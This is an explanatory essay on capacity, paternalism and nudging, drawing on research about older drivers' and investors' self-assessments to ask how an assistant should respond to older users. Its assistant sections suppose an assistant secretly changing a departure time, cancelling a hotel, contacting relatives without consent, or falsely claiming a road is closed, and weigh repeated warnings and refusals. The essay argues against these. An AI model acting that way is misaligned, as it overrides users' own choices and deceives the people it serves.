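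Some critics reply that higher stakes don't change what a person can do. A cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is no less able when a place at chef school depends on the next one. Under the sliding scale, a patient can also have capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although both choices require her to understand the same facts.

The legal scholar Elyn Saks objected that the scale lets the assessor's values affect the standard. The assessor has to decide which outcome is harmful before setting the standard, and Saks asked, "who is to define harm?" Suppose a woman would rather accept a small risk of dying on the road than miss a friend's funeral. An assessor who thinks the funeral is unimportant will see a dangerous choice with little to gain, and will hold her to a higher standard than an assessor who shares her priorities.

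*Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) separates three things that could increase with risk: the ability the person needs, the evidence the assessor needs, and the effort put into the assessment. It argues that the Act allows only extra effort, because the Act sets one standard of ability for every decision and, in court, one standard of proof. Risk still matters indirectly, because dangerous choices usually have more consequences to understand. In the paper's example, two men with similar head injuries want to make a speculative investment. One would risk a tiny part of his savings, but the other would risk nearly everything, so he must also understand how a loss could affect his ability to pay for care.

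After nearly 50 years of debate, risk-sensitive standards still have defenders, including Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) tries to justify such standards without balancing freedom against welfare. It treats them as a matter of evidence, drawing on what a reasonable person would choose and on the usual assumption that patients have capacity. This does not fully answer Saks, because someone still has to say what is reasonable.

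Assessing a person's judgement more carefully as the risk rises seems the easiest approach to defend. The assessor's values still influence which choices get extra questions, but the person can answer those questions, and the standard they must meet stays the same.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. But he thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is only possible, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

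The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or if they need time to find out whether it is. Not knowing an important fact can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides informed and voluntary choices.

The mistaken driver is like the man at the bridge, except that there is time to warn him. Telling him how night vision changes with age and asking when he last drove in the dark would at most be soft paternalism. If he understood the risk to himself and still wanted to go, stopping him for his own sake would be hard paternalism. The distinction fails if others treat every choice they dislike as uninformed, so they need evidence of a mistake beyond their own disapproval.

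### Dignity of risk and supported decision-making

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about the "dignity of risk". He argued that carers who remove every danger also deny people ordinary experiences and treat them as less than full adults. The idea has since spread to the care of older people. A man who gives up his ladder, his car and his evening walks may be safer, but he has lost much of the life he was trying to protect. Perske was defending reasonable risks, and a person who does not know about a danger hasn't chosen to accept it.

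Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they may need to use it. In supported decision-making, a helper explains the options or helps the person express a choice, and the person decides. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention went further, calling on governments to abolish systems in which one person decides for another and rejecting tests that remove legal capacity because of how someone makes decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their best interests.

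The Act requires support, but if that support fails, it still allows someone else to make the decision, so it falls short of the committee's position. Shipsides and colleagues expect laws based on capacity to remain in many countries for the foreseeable future. A helper who provides support can end up making the decision by choosing which facts to explain, so Article 12 also requires safeguards against undue influence.

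An assistant could do much of this supporting work. It could explain the night drive in short sentences, compare it with a morning departure and repeat the comparison as often as the user likes. Appelbaum notes that a trusted companion can help a frightened patient think clearly, so the assistant might also suggest that the user talk the trip over with a friend.

### Nudges

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term popular in *Nudge* (2008). An assistant would nudge the drivers if it listed a morning departure first, or filled in 9 a.m. as the start time and let them change it.

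Thaler and Sunstein argue that some steering is unavoidable. An assistant has to list one departure time first, so it may as well be one that is likely to suit the user. Critics such as the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply that many nudges work by exploiting lapses in people's reasoning, whereas a warning gives people a reason they can examine and reject. A default time probably works best on users who aren't paying attention, including those who find the screen hard to follow. In theory these users can still choose another time, but they may never notice the alternatives.

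An assistant can answer part of this objection by being open about its steering. If it says "I've put the morning first because the roads will be light", the user knows she is being steered and can disagree. If it hid the evening option or falsely claimed that the road was closed, it would be deceiving her. She should also be able to turn the steering off. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, cites research in which older adults who liked exercise reminders insisted on being able to disable them.

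### The case for protection and the case for autonomy

The best argument for protection starts from what the person wants. The driver with dementia wants to arrive safely, but her illness makes her forget the evidence that she may not. Leaving her alone does little to help her live by her own values. Professionals also often fail to notice that a person lacks capacity. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 hospital inpatients which estimated that up to 48% lacked capacity to consent to treatment. Their clinical teams had recognised incapacity in only about a quarter of them. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after doctors accepted a patient's repeated refusals of life-saving treatment without questioning his capacity, although he had shown symptoms of a mental disorder.

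A defender of autonomy can reply that this argument applies only to people whose decision-making is impaired, and that somebody has to identify them first. The court criticised the Ukrainian doctors for failing to check the patient's capacity, but it did not hold that they should have ignored a valid refusal.

The best argument for autonomy is that adults have to live with the results of their choices and usually know better than anyone else what matters to them. Those who would overrule them also make mistakes. In a study that Appelbaum describes, five doctors who watched recordings of capacity assessments agreed about who was competent only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An adult who wrongly loses control of a decision may find it hard to get back, especially if others treat her protests as further evidence of confusion.

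A defender of protection can answer that doctors can improve, since their agreement rose to 0.46 when researchers gave them specific legal standards to apply. The defender can add that people who know what matters to them may still not know how well they see in the dark.

Both arguments support giving the mistaken driver accurate information about his eyesight, because it helps him stay safe and decide whether to drive. They conflict only if he understands the danger and still wants to go. In that case, if the risk is his alone, the argument for autonomy is stronger, because protecting him would mean replacing his values with someone else's.

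### Harm to other people

The night drive also puts other people at risk. Mill objected to compelling people for their own good, but he accepted that society may use force to prevent harm to others. A capable adult has the right to refuse an amputation that would save her life, but not to endanger a cyclist. If she can't see well enough to drive, fully understanding the danger does not make the drive acceptable.

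Stopping the driver to protect the cyclist is not paternalism, so her capacity and whether she chose voluntarily no longer settle the matter. The decision depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether a milder measure would prevent it. In *A Local Authority v JB*, the Supreme Court held that the consequences a person must be able to understand to have capacity can include those for other people. But a driver who passes that test may still be unfit to drive.

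Concern for others does not justify acting on weak evidence, such as a driver's age. Every driver puts other people at some risk, and a capable older driver poses no more risk than society already accepts from drivers in general.

### What follows for an assistant

An assistant could ask a user Appelbaum's questions, but it could not carry out a capacity assessment. It may lack information about who is typing, whether a relative is supplying the answers, or whether an infection or a new medicine is causing confusion. It also has no legal authority to act on a conclusion about capacity. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a person who provides care or treatment after taking reasonable steps to establish that someone lacks capacity, but software is not a legal person, and planning a car journey is not obviously care.

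Most of what an assistant does doesn't overrule anyone. If it gives the driver facts about night vision, she can ignore them. If it declines to plan the route, she can use a map or another app, though a refusal has a greater effect on someone who arranges everything through a voice assistant. An assistant that can act for her could overrule her by cancelling her hotel or secretly changing her departure time. If it contacted a relative without her consent, she could still make the decision but would lose control over who knows about it. Letting an assistant make bookings does not mean she has agreed to let it supervise her.

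Doubting someone's factual self-assessment is different from overruling their values. A test of reaction time could show that "I react as fast as ever" is false, but no test can correct a value such as "I would rather take the risk than miss the funeral." Giving someone good evidence about their reactions doesn't take any choice away from them. It may make the choice more their own, since Mill's man about to cross an unsafe bridge gains nothing from not knowing the danger.

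But an older user who says "I'm fine to drive" is expressing both a belief about her ability and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An assistant can question the belief without claiming to know what the trip is worth to her.

An assistant can also pressure a user by repeating its doubts. If it warns her about driving at night before every trip, she may give in because she is tired of the warning, or because she wrongly assumes that the assistant knows something about her that justifies it. If the doubt rests only on her age, she can fairly object that the assistant has judged her as a member of a group. Asking her one question about her recent night driving avoids most of these problems and leaves the decision with her.

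## What should an assistant consider when an older user says they drive well?

Most older people who say they drive well are right, but many unsafe drivers say it too. The best evidence on how far to trust the claim comes from studies that compare drivers' ratings of their own driving with those of an instructor or other expert who rides with them on a road test.

### Self-ratings and road tests

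In *Not all older adults have insight into their driving abilities*, Wood, Lacherez and Anstey tested the driving of 270 people aged 70 to 88, recruited through the electoral roll. The test identified 47 (17%) as potentially unsafe, and about two thirds of those 47 described their own driving as good to excellent. Drivers who made errors so serious that the instructor had to take control of the car rated themselves no lower than the others did.

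More than half of all participants rated themselves good to excellent, so the share of unsafe drivers in that group was between 12% and 23%. An assistant that began with a 17% estimate that the user was an unsafe driver would have little reason to change it on hearing "I drive well".

Self-ratings were just as uninformative among people whose driving had already caused concern. Rosenfeld, Goverover and Weiss (2022), in *Self-awareness predicts fitness to drive among adults referred to occupational therapy evaluation*, studied 39 older drivers at an Israeli hospital clinic, where an occupational therapist found 23 fit to drive and 16 unfit. Each driver rated their own driving on seven questions worth up to 35 points in total. Before the road test, the fit drivers gave themselves 31 points on average and the unfit drivers 29. The driving instructor, who had not seen the results of the clinic's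 other tests, gave the fit drivers 29 and the unfit drivers 14. Even after making mistakes on the test, the unfit drivers gave themselves 28.

Healthy volunteers seem to judge themselves better. Schlueter, Austerschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of on-road driving performance is associated with reduced driving safety*, found that 25% of 59 healthy older drivers overestimated their performance and none underestimated it. The overestimators drove worse and covered less distance each year. They later had more near misses and caused more minor accidents.

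A later study by some of the same researchers, *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance* (Schlueter, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern. The researchers tested 17 healthy drivers aged 65 to 87 and 12 stroke survivors aged 52 to 83 on an 18 km route. The stroke survivors took the test two months after their stroke, and everyone repeated it four months later. After each drive, the driver and an expert each rated it from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory). The researchers counted a self-rating as accurate if it was within half a point of the expert's.

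| Group | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 healthy drivers, both tests | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 stroke survivors, first test | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 12 stroke survivors, second test | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Four of the stroke survivors were unfit to drive at the first test and two at the second, but none of the 12 rated themselves as unfit either time.

### Why the results conflict

Chance can explain part of the disagreement about healthy drivers. Two of the 17 healthy drivers (12%) overestimated themselves, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%, which includes the 25% in the 2023 study. Chance is a poor explanation for why nearly half of the 17 underestimated themselves and none of the healthy drivers in the 2023 study did. The marking may explain that difference, because the 17 marked themselves about half a point worse than the expert did,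 on average. If the expert had been slightly stricter, many of the "underestimators" would have counted as accurate.

Researchers also measure different things and test different groups. Wood and colleagues counted unsafe drivers who thought well of their driving, which leaves out safe drivers who rated themselves too highly. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested people referred for an assessment, so they were bound to find more unfit drivers. *Self-perception of driving abilities in older age*, a review of 25 studies by Huang, Luster and colleagues, found that methods varied considerably and that some studies relied on questionnaires alone. Even so, the studies overwhelmingly reported that older drivers rate themselves highly, often too highly.

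The study of 12 stroke survivors is reasonable evidence that stroke survivors overestimate their driving more than healthy people do, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap between the groups. It is poor evidence of how many stroke survivors overestimate their driving. Ten of the 12 were men, and the researchers had recruited 30 patients, some of whom left because they were afraid of the road test. An assistant should therefore not tell a user that 42% of stroke survivors overrate their driving.

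Anstey suggested to the Australian website YourLifeChoices that drivers overestimate their ability partly because "you don't get any feedback unless you have a crash". A driver who drifts across a lane on an empty road gets home with no sign that anything went wrong.

### Dementia and what relatives notice

Dementia makes unsafe driving much more common, but some people with dementia can still drive safely. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder* (Jacobs, Hart and Roos, 2017) reviews 31 studies of Alzheimer's disease. In two, 62% and 65% of the patients failed a road test, but in two others examiners classed only 18% and 19% as unsafe. The studies probably differed in how ill the patients were and how strict the examiners were. *The trail making test as a screening instrument for driving performance* (Vaucher, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which 40% of drivers with severe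 cognitive impairment still drove competently. A diagnosis is therefore a strong reason to take a road test, and to repeat it as the disease advances.

Anosognosia can make these drivers' own accounts unreliable, but a spouse may not be a good judge either. One study that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed compared how 75 drivers with Alzheimer's performed on the road with how other people rated them. Ratings from spouses and clinicians matched the driving poorly, while those from adult children matched it best. A spouse who notices forgetfulness at home may still misjudge driving, perhaps because the couple depend on the car.

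In *Are Older Adults Planning for their Transportation Futures?*, Bayne, Siegfried and Witt-Swanson (2025) surveyed 1,010 Americans aged 50 and over about giving up driving. They found that 51% trusted a spouse or partner to talk to them about it, 48% an adult child and 41% their primary care provider. An assistant should still be only slightly reassured if a user says "my wife thinks I'm fine". It should give more weight to hearing that the user's son no longer lets him drive the grandchildren.

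A doctor's silence about an older user's driving is also not reassuring, because the doctor may not have discussed it with them. *GPs' awareness of car driving among oldest patients* covered 81 very old patients whose family doctors either believed they drove or did not know whether they did. The doctors had not discussed fitness to drive with 55 of them.

### How dangerous is an unsafe driver?

New Zealand used to require drivers to take a road test every two years from the age of 80, so the researchers Keall and Frith could compare test results with later crashes. According to Vaucher and colleagues, drivers who failed had about 1.7 times the risk of being in a crash that injured someone during the next two years. But few drivers in either group had such a crash, about 12 in every 1,000 who failed and about seven in every 1,000 who didn't.

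These figures probably understate the danger, partly because they leave out crashes that only damaged property. Keall and Frith also counted crashes only from the time a driver obtained a licence under the new system, so they seem to have missed people who failed and never passed, who were probably the least safe. Vaucher and colleagues point out that the increase in risk is similar to that from driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Many countries punish people for taking that risk, although drinkers, unlike older drivers, choose to impair themselves.

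In the formula for warning the three 78-year-olds, *H* is the average harm per trip by unsafe drivers. Most of those trips end without a crash, so *H* is much smaller than the harm done by a crash. A four-hour night drive is riskier than a trip to the shops, so *H* should be higher for that request than for most others.

Age is a poor guide to which drivers are dangerous. *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers* (Keall and Woodbury, 2014) cites evidence that older drivers, on average, do not crash more often per licensed driver. They may still crash more often per kilometre, because they drive less.

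Brief tests identify unfit drivers better than age does, but they still raise many false alarms. Vaucher and colleagues gave 404 Swiss drivers aged 70 and over a paper test in which they joined numbered and lettered circles in order. The test flagged 148 people, but driving instructors rated only 14 of them as poor drivers. In a study described by The New Daily (2020), more accurate off-road tests identified 77% of the drivers who failed on the road and cleared 82% of those who passed. If ten in every 100 drivers were unfit, such tests would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 16 others. An assistant with only a conversation to go on would probably do worse.

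### What people lose when they stop driving

Giving up driving also seems to do harm, but the amount is hard to measure because illness makes people both stop driving and become more likely to be depressed or die.

*DRIVING CESSATION IS ASSOCIATED WITH POORER MENTAL HEALTH* (Stinchcombe, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,415 former drivers with 44,694 current drivers in a Canadian study of people aged 45 to 85. The former drivers had 2.48 times the odds of depression after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, self-rated health, social support and community participation. The data came from a single point in time, so some people may have stopped driving because they were depressed. Self-rated health is also a rough measure, so some of the difference probably still reflects illness. But people can lose friends and activities because they stop driving, so adjusting for social support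 and community participation may hide part of the harm.

Keall and Woodbury describe an American study that followed older people for six years and found that stopping driving was the strongest predictor of depression, even after adjusting for health. They also cite an analysis which found that New Zealanders aged 75 and over who no longer had access to a car walked or rode as passengers for a larger share of their trips, but travelled less overall. Jacobs and colleagues list social isolation among the effects that research has linked to giving up driving.

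Poor health explains more of the link between stopping driving and mortality. Yu, Kahana and colleagues followed 1,000 older Americans for ten years and found that non-drivers had a 76% higher risk of dying (*Gender Differences in Mortality Risk After Driving Cessation*, 2020). Differences in health accounted for the whole link among men and part of it among women. Even the result for men doesn't prove that stopping was harmless, because this analysis can't show whether poor health made them stop driving or stopping made their health worse.

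Suicide linked to losing the ability to drive is rare. Ko, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Science Approach*, searched American records of 65,942 suicides and undetermined deaths among people aged 55 and over. In 305 of them, or about 0.5%, the record mentioned that the person had stopped driving, lost a licence or was under pressure to stop. (The paper prints 0.04%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The records mentioned physical or mental impairment in 157 of these cases and alcohol in 68, so driving was seldom the only problem. In 13 cases, the person had begun to talk about suicide as a direct result of losing the ability to drive. If a user says anything similar, an assistant should treat it as an emergency and leave driving for later.

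An illness that makes someone unsafe on the road can also leave them depressed and housebound once they stop driving. A safe driver who gives up the car because an assistant wrongly doubted them loses the same mobility, without making the road any safer.

### Do doctors' warnings work?

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of doctors' warnings to unfit drivers. The best evidence is a 2012 Canadian study by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning unfit drivers cuts crash-related ER visits, study finds* (2012), it followed 100,075 patients in Ontario whose doctors had warned them not to drive. In the three years before the warning, crashes sent the driver to an emergency department at a rate of 4.76 per 1,000 patients a year. In the year afterwards, the rate was 2.73, which the researchers described as a 45% fall. That is about one fewer such crash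 a year for every 490 people warned.

As New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) explains, the researchers did not assign warnings at random, so they could not prove that the warnings caused the drop in crashes. Some of the drop may be a statistical effect. EBSCO's *Physicians' Warnings to Unfit Drivers May Reduce Emergency Department Visits for Accidents* reports that 98% of the warnings came before any crash that needed emergency care, but the other 2% of patients could account for every crash in the "before" period. If those crashes prompted the warnings, the "before" rate overstates how often these patients normally crashed.

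The warnings may also have done harm, since patients were afterwards more likely to seek treatment for depression and less likely to go back to the doctor. The typical patient was 60, so the results may not apply to people of 80. *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians* describes mixed results from studies of doctors reporting impaired drivers to the authorities, and a concern that some safe drivers could lose their licences.

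An assistant's warning would probably have less effect than a doctor's. The Ontario doctors knew their patients' diagnoses, and a patient will probably take a doctor more seriously than a chatbot.

### What helps drivers to judge themselves

An assistant could most easily copy an online decision aid, a set of pages that helps a person think through a choice. In *IS IT TIME TO STOP DRIVING?*, Omeragic, Meador and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 301 American drivers aged 70 and over to use such an aid or read other information online. All had at least one diagnosis that makes people more likely to stop driving, but none had significant cognitive impairment.

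| Outcome | Decision aid | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict (lower is better) | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Knowledge (higher is better) | 88.9 | 79.9 |

The people who used the aid were less torn about the decision and knew more, but they were no more confident in their ability to make it. The differences were modest, and these outcomes don't show whether anyone drove more safely. The trial also excluded people like the driver with dementia, so it provides no evidence about them.

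Feedback on a person's own driving has a clearer effect on how they drive. In *Improving the Driving of Community-Dwelling Older Canadians*, Vrkljan, Sangrar and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some older drivers to a training programme that gave them individual feedback with video. Four weeks later, these drivers made about ten fewer errors on the road than at the start, while the control group made about two more. The trial counted errors, not crashes, and four weeks is a short time. By contrast, the unfit drivers studied by Rosenfeld and colleagues rated themselves much the same after taking a road test. Drivers may need someone to point out their mistakes. An assistant can't do that from a conversation, but it can suggest a lesson with an instructor.

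Longer programmes look promising, but the evidence for them is weaker. Sasaki, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Proactive Driving Transition Class on Extending Safe Driving*, studied a free monthly class in the Japanese city of Chitose. It combines safe-driving advice and exercises with discussion of life without a car, and participants can have an instructor assess them on the road. Of 71 regular participants, 40 said they had begun to think about when to give up their licence, 16 had tried public transport for trips they usually drove, and seven had seen an eye doctor. The 29 people who repeated the road assessment a year later lost far fewer points for errors than they had the first time.

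The study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers. They also drove the same 10 km route both times, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the road. Also, 48 of the 71 said they felt more confident about continuing to drive. That is good only if their confidence was justified, and the study did not compare it with their driving.

### Licensing rules

According to *Advice for Elderly Drivers in a German Memory Clinic*, a car licence in Germany lasts for life without further medical checks. German law relies on drivers to judge their own fitness, which the road-test studies suggest many unfit drivers cannot do. Some other European countries require renewal from age 70 based on the driver's own declaration, and some require medical examinations from as early as 45. A comparison of seven European countries in 2008 found no evidence that any of these approaches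 made drivers over 65 safer.

Asian countries rely more on lessons and cognitive tests. *Comparison of traffic collision victims between older and younger drivers* reports that Japan has required drivers aged 70 and over to take a driving lesson since 2002, and has required those aged 75 and over to take a cognitive test since 2009. South Korea changed its law in 2018 to make drivers aged 75 and over renew their licenses every three years and attend a safety lesson that includes a cognitive test.

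Compulsory road tests have not had a clear effect on safety. New Zealand dropped its test at the end of 2006, and Keall and Woodbury found no visible change in injuries or in how much older people drove. Only about 5% of drivers had been failing, so the study could have missed a small effect. *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* found no significant effect on fatal crashes in the few American states that required road tests between 1986 and 2011.

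A European Union directive adopted in October 2025 requires a medical check, or an alternative such as a self-assessment form, when drivers obtain or renew a licence, and lets countries require more frequent renewal from the age of 65. Illinois, by contrast, relaxed its rules in July 2026, raising the age for a compulsory road test from 79 to 87. An assistant should therefore look up the current rule where the user lives, and shouldn't treat a valid licence as proof that they can drive safely.

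### What to ask

Specific questions can reveal difficulties that a general self-rating misses. Someone who says "I drive well" may readily admit that headlights bother them. Most of the drivers Wood and colleagues tested rated their driving good to excellent, but participants also reported difficulty at night, in the wet, in unfamiliar areas and when driving into the sun.

The assistant should first ask each of the three 78-year-olds about their most recent drive at night. If the person answers "last week, no trouble", the assistant can plan the route without further questions.

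The assistant should next ask when the user last had an eye test, which is more useful than asking how well they see, because people can lose vision without noticing. In the study that The New Daily describes, 20% of drivers with impaired vision failed the road test, compared with 8% of the control group and 11% of those with minor cognitive impairments. Ko and colleagues cite a 1995 Californian report in which 25% of licence applicants aged 70 and over failed a standard eye chart test, compared with 5% of those aged 40 to 51.

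The assistant should also ask about near misses and new scrapes on the car, since drivers who overestimated their ability in the 2023 study had more near misses and minor accidents. Drivers may not notice every near miss, so an answer of "none" is only mildly reassuring. Getting lost on a familiar road is a more serious sign, and a user who mentions it should see a doctor, whether or not they make the trip. If the user is willing, the assistant can suggest asking an adult son or daughter who has recently been in the car about their driving.

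Some medicines cause drowsiness or slow reactions, so the assistant should ask about any new ones. A pharmacist can say whether a particular medicine affects driving. The assistant should also ask about any recent illness, especially a stroke. Schlueter and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that 46% of stroke patients fail a practical driving test and that only 10% of those who return to driving have a formal assessment first.

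The assistant shouldn't ask all of this at once, or before every journey. One or two questions that fit the trip are enough unless an answer raises a concern.

Finally, the assistant can ask how else the user could get there. Doctors in New Zealand can recommend a licence that rules out night driving or limits driving to within 10 km of home, so an older driver may be able to keep driving with restrictions instead of stopping altogether. Any of the three could also leave in the morning, take a train or accept a lift.

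## What happens when an older user overrates their skill with money?

Older people who overrate their skill with money risk losing some of it, and the losses can build up for years before anyone notices. Unlike the harm from a car crash, these losses fall mainly on the user and their family. They can be hard to undo because a retired person has few ways to earn the money back. A user might express this confidence to an assistant by saying "I've always managed my own investments" or "I know a good deal when I see one".

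### Wealth losses after an unnoticed memory loss

In *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024) used data from a representative panel of Americans aged 50 and over who are interviewed every two years. They followed 16,270 participants aged 50 to 80 who answered the questions about money for their households. At each interview between 1998 and 2014, participants said whether their memory was better, about the same or worse than at the previous interview. They then heard ten words and tried to recall them, once immediately and again a few minutes later, for a total score out of 20.

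Mazzonna and Peracchi counted a drop of 20% or more in memory score between interviews as a severe memory loss. These losses were often milder than the name suggests. A drop from ten to eight would qualify, and about 60% of participants had at least one severe loss. The researchers called people "unaware" if they had a severe loss but said their memory was the same or better, which was true of 77% of those with a severe loss.

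People's reports of changes in their memory were a poor guide to their scores. Among people with a severe loss, 23% said their memory had got worse, compared with 20% of those without one. Some of the "unaware" people may have been right that their memory had not got worse, because scores on a short word test vary from day to day. People who had a severe loss between one pair of interviews had about a 9% chance of another over the next two years, compared with about 28% for people who had not. One would expect this difference if some of the people with a severe loss had simply done unusually well at one interview and badly at the next.

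Even with this rough measure, people who were unaware of their memory loss lost more money. Over the two years between interviews, their households' wealth fell by about $31,000 more than that of people with no memory loss, after adjusting for age, education, earlier wealth and other differences. For people who had noticed their memory loss, the extra fall was about $5,000, which could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups was 6.8% of average wealth.

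The losses fell mainly on the wealthy. People in the richest quarter who were unaware of their memory loss lost about $52,000 more than similar people without memory loss, while those in the poorer half showed no clear loss. Most of the losses were in financial assets such as shares, and the average fall was about 10% of people's initial financial wealth. Unaware people who had recently traded shares lost the most, about $58,000 of financial wealth. If the person with unnoticed memory loss did not handle the household's money, the loss was small and could be due to chance.

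*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Cheipesh, Fawaz and Mira, 2025), a preliminary European study of 11,910 people aged 60 to 80, also found that those who were unaware of their decline were more likely to lose wealth, especially if they were men.

### Could something else explain the losses?

Losing money is stressful, so it might lower memory scores rather than result from poor memory. To test this, Mazzonna and Peracchi calculated how much each household would have gained or lost if its investments had simply followed the market. People whose investments would have done badly by this measure were no more likely to have memory loss or to be unaware of it. People unaware of their memory loss were also no more depressed than those who had noticed it.

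People may also run down their savings for good reasons, such as expecting to die sooner, facing medical bills, or wanting to help their children. But the unaware group did not expect shorter lives, and there was no clear increase in their medical costs, general spending, or gifts to children.

Unaware people did worse than market returns on their own mix of investments would predict, so owning investments that did badly everywhere doesn't fully explain their results.

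A forgetful person might also leave an account out of the interview, so that their reported wealth fell but their actual wealth did not. The survey asks people to check their answers when an asset's value seems to have changed a lot, and the unaware group showed no sign of misreporting more than the aware group. But the researchers could not compare the answers with actual financial statements.

Mazzonna and Peracchi conclude that bad investment decisions are the most likely cause. Fraud may also have contributed, since savings and valuables fell too. They saw only the results of people's decisions, so they could not distinguish bad investments from fraud. They also could not rule out some unmeasured trait that makes people both overconfident and careless with money. The result depends partly on the method. Awareness made no clear difference when they used the exact change in memory score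 and assumed that each word lost had the same effect. It mattered only when they allowed large drops in score to have a different effect from small ones.

The study is fairly good evidence that unnoticed decline is costly for wealthy people who trade shares. It gives an assistant much less reason to worry about someone who lives on a pension and has a small savings account.

### Showing investors their own memory score

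If unawareness causes some of these losses, telling people about their decline might prevent them. *Cognitive Decline and Financial Decision-Making* (Mazzonna, Orsenigo and Peracchi, 2026) tested this with about 3,000 members of the American Association of Individual Investors, of whom about 2,400 finished the survey. Their average age was 73, 93% were men, 64% had a graduate degree and about a quarter had more than $5 million in financial wealth.

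The investors rated their memory on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". They then saw eight words for two seconds each and picked out those they recognised from a longer list. The researchers classed people as unaware if they rated their memory "very good" or "excellent" but recognised five words or fewer.

The researchers then randomly assigned the investors to four groups. One group saw their own score, another read a short warning that memory decline can damage financial decisions and cause large losses, a third received both, and a fourth received neither. All the investors then advised an imaginary 70-year-old friend, John, who managed his own investments but had begun to forget passwords and get sums wrong. Finally, they said what they would do if they noticed such signs in themselves. About a fifth had already noticed such signs, and they reported what they had actually done.

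Among unaware investors who received no information, about 51% said they would get help from a professional adviser and 28% said they would take less financial risk. Among those who saw their score, the figures were about 69% and 47%. Seeing the score had almost no effect on what the other investors said they would do. The effect on unaware investors was 19 percentage points larger for using an adviser and 18 points larger for taking less risk.

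The general warning had no significant effect on either group. But this doesn't show that the warning was useless, because each condition included only about 65 unaware investors. Their stated use of an adviser was about 12 points higher with the warning and 19 points higher with the score, and the gap between those two effects is well within the margin of error. The true effect of the score could be anywhere from about 1 to 37 points. The result for advisers held when the researchers defined unawareness in three other ways, but the result for risk did not remain statistically significant.

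The score had no clear effect on the advice that unaware investors gave John. This suggests that the score changed how they saw their own situation but not their general views about ageing and money.

A serious limitation is that the survey asked most investors to imagine they had noticed their decline, but unaware people are the least likely to notice it. Someone may sincerely say he would hire an adviser if he started forgetting passwords, but when that happens, he may think the website is at fault. The investors were also far richer, better educated and more likely to be male than older people in general.

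The investors might also be no better off with their new choices. Advisers charge fees and can have interests of their own, and someone who sells shares because of one bad score on an eight-word test may give up returns for no reason. Mazzonna and Peracchi warn that people who delegate their finances need to keep a close watch on whoever takes over.

### How much does a confident self-rating tell an assistant?

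The survey also shows how closely the investors' self-ratings matched their scores. The table below converts the survey's percentages into numbers per 1,000 investors. A low score means five words or fewer.

| Self-rated memory | Investors | Low scorers | Share with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 169 | 33 | 20% |
| Very good | 474 | 87 | 18% |
| Good | 286 | 63 | 22% |
| Fair or poor | 71 | 20 | 28% |
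| All | 1,000 | 203 | 20% |

Before hearing anything from one of these investors, an assistant should put the chance of a low score at about 20%. If he then says that his memory is very good or excellent, that estimate should barely change, because 120 of the 643 investors who said so scored low, or about 19%. (The presentation gives a slightly lower number of unaware investors, which would make it 18%.) Investors who called their memory excellent did no better than those who called it very good.

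Low self-ratings were only slightly more informative. Investors who rated their memory fair or poor had a 28% chance of a low score, so most of them did well on the test too.

Part of the mismatch comes from the test. An eight-word task is a rough measure of memory, and a low score does not mean that someone has an impairment. The task also didn't involve money. Giannouli and Tsolaki did test financial skills in their study of Greek patients, and the groups with the worst average scores rated themselves highest.

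### What bank statements show

Self-reports seem more useful when people talk about a particular problem. *The WALLET Study* (Lichtenberg, Tarraf and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Wayne State University in Detroit that compares what older people say with their bank records. Participants aged 60 and over provide 12 months of statements from their main current account. The researchers add up income and spending, look for missed bills, late fees and unusual payments, and telephone the participants to ask about them. Someone with an income of $100,000 who spends $110,000 has overspent by 10%.

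Flores, Hall and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Subjective Cognitive Decline and Excessive Spending in WALLET study participants*, studied 83 people with early memory loss. Twenty-five said their memory loss was affecting their financial decisions, and 58 said it was not. Overspending was significantly more common among the 25, with a correlation of about 0.33 between what people said and whether they overspent. The 25 also scored higher on a measure of vulnerability to financial exploitation. Some of them may have blamed their memory only because they had already noticed the overspending, but their answers would still be useful to an assistant.

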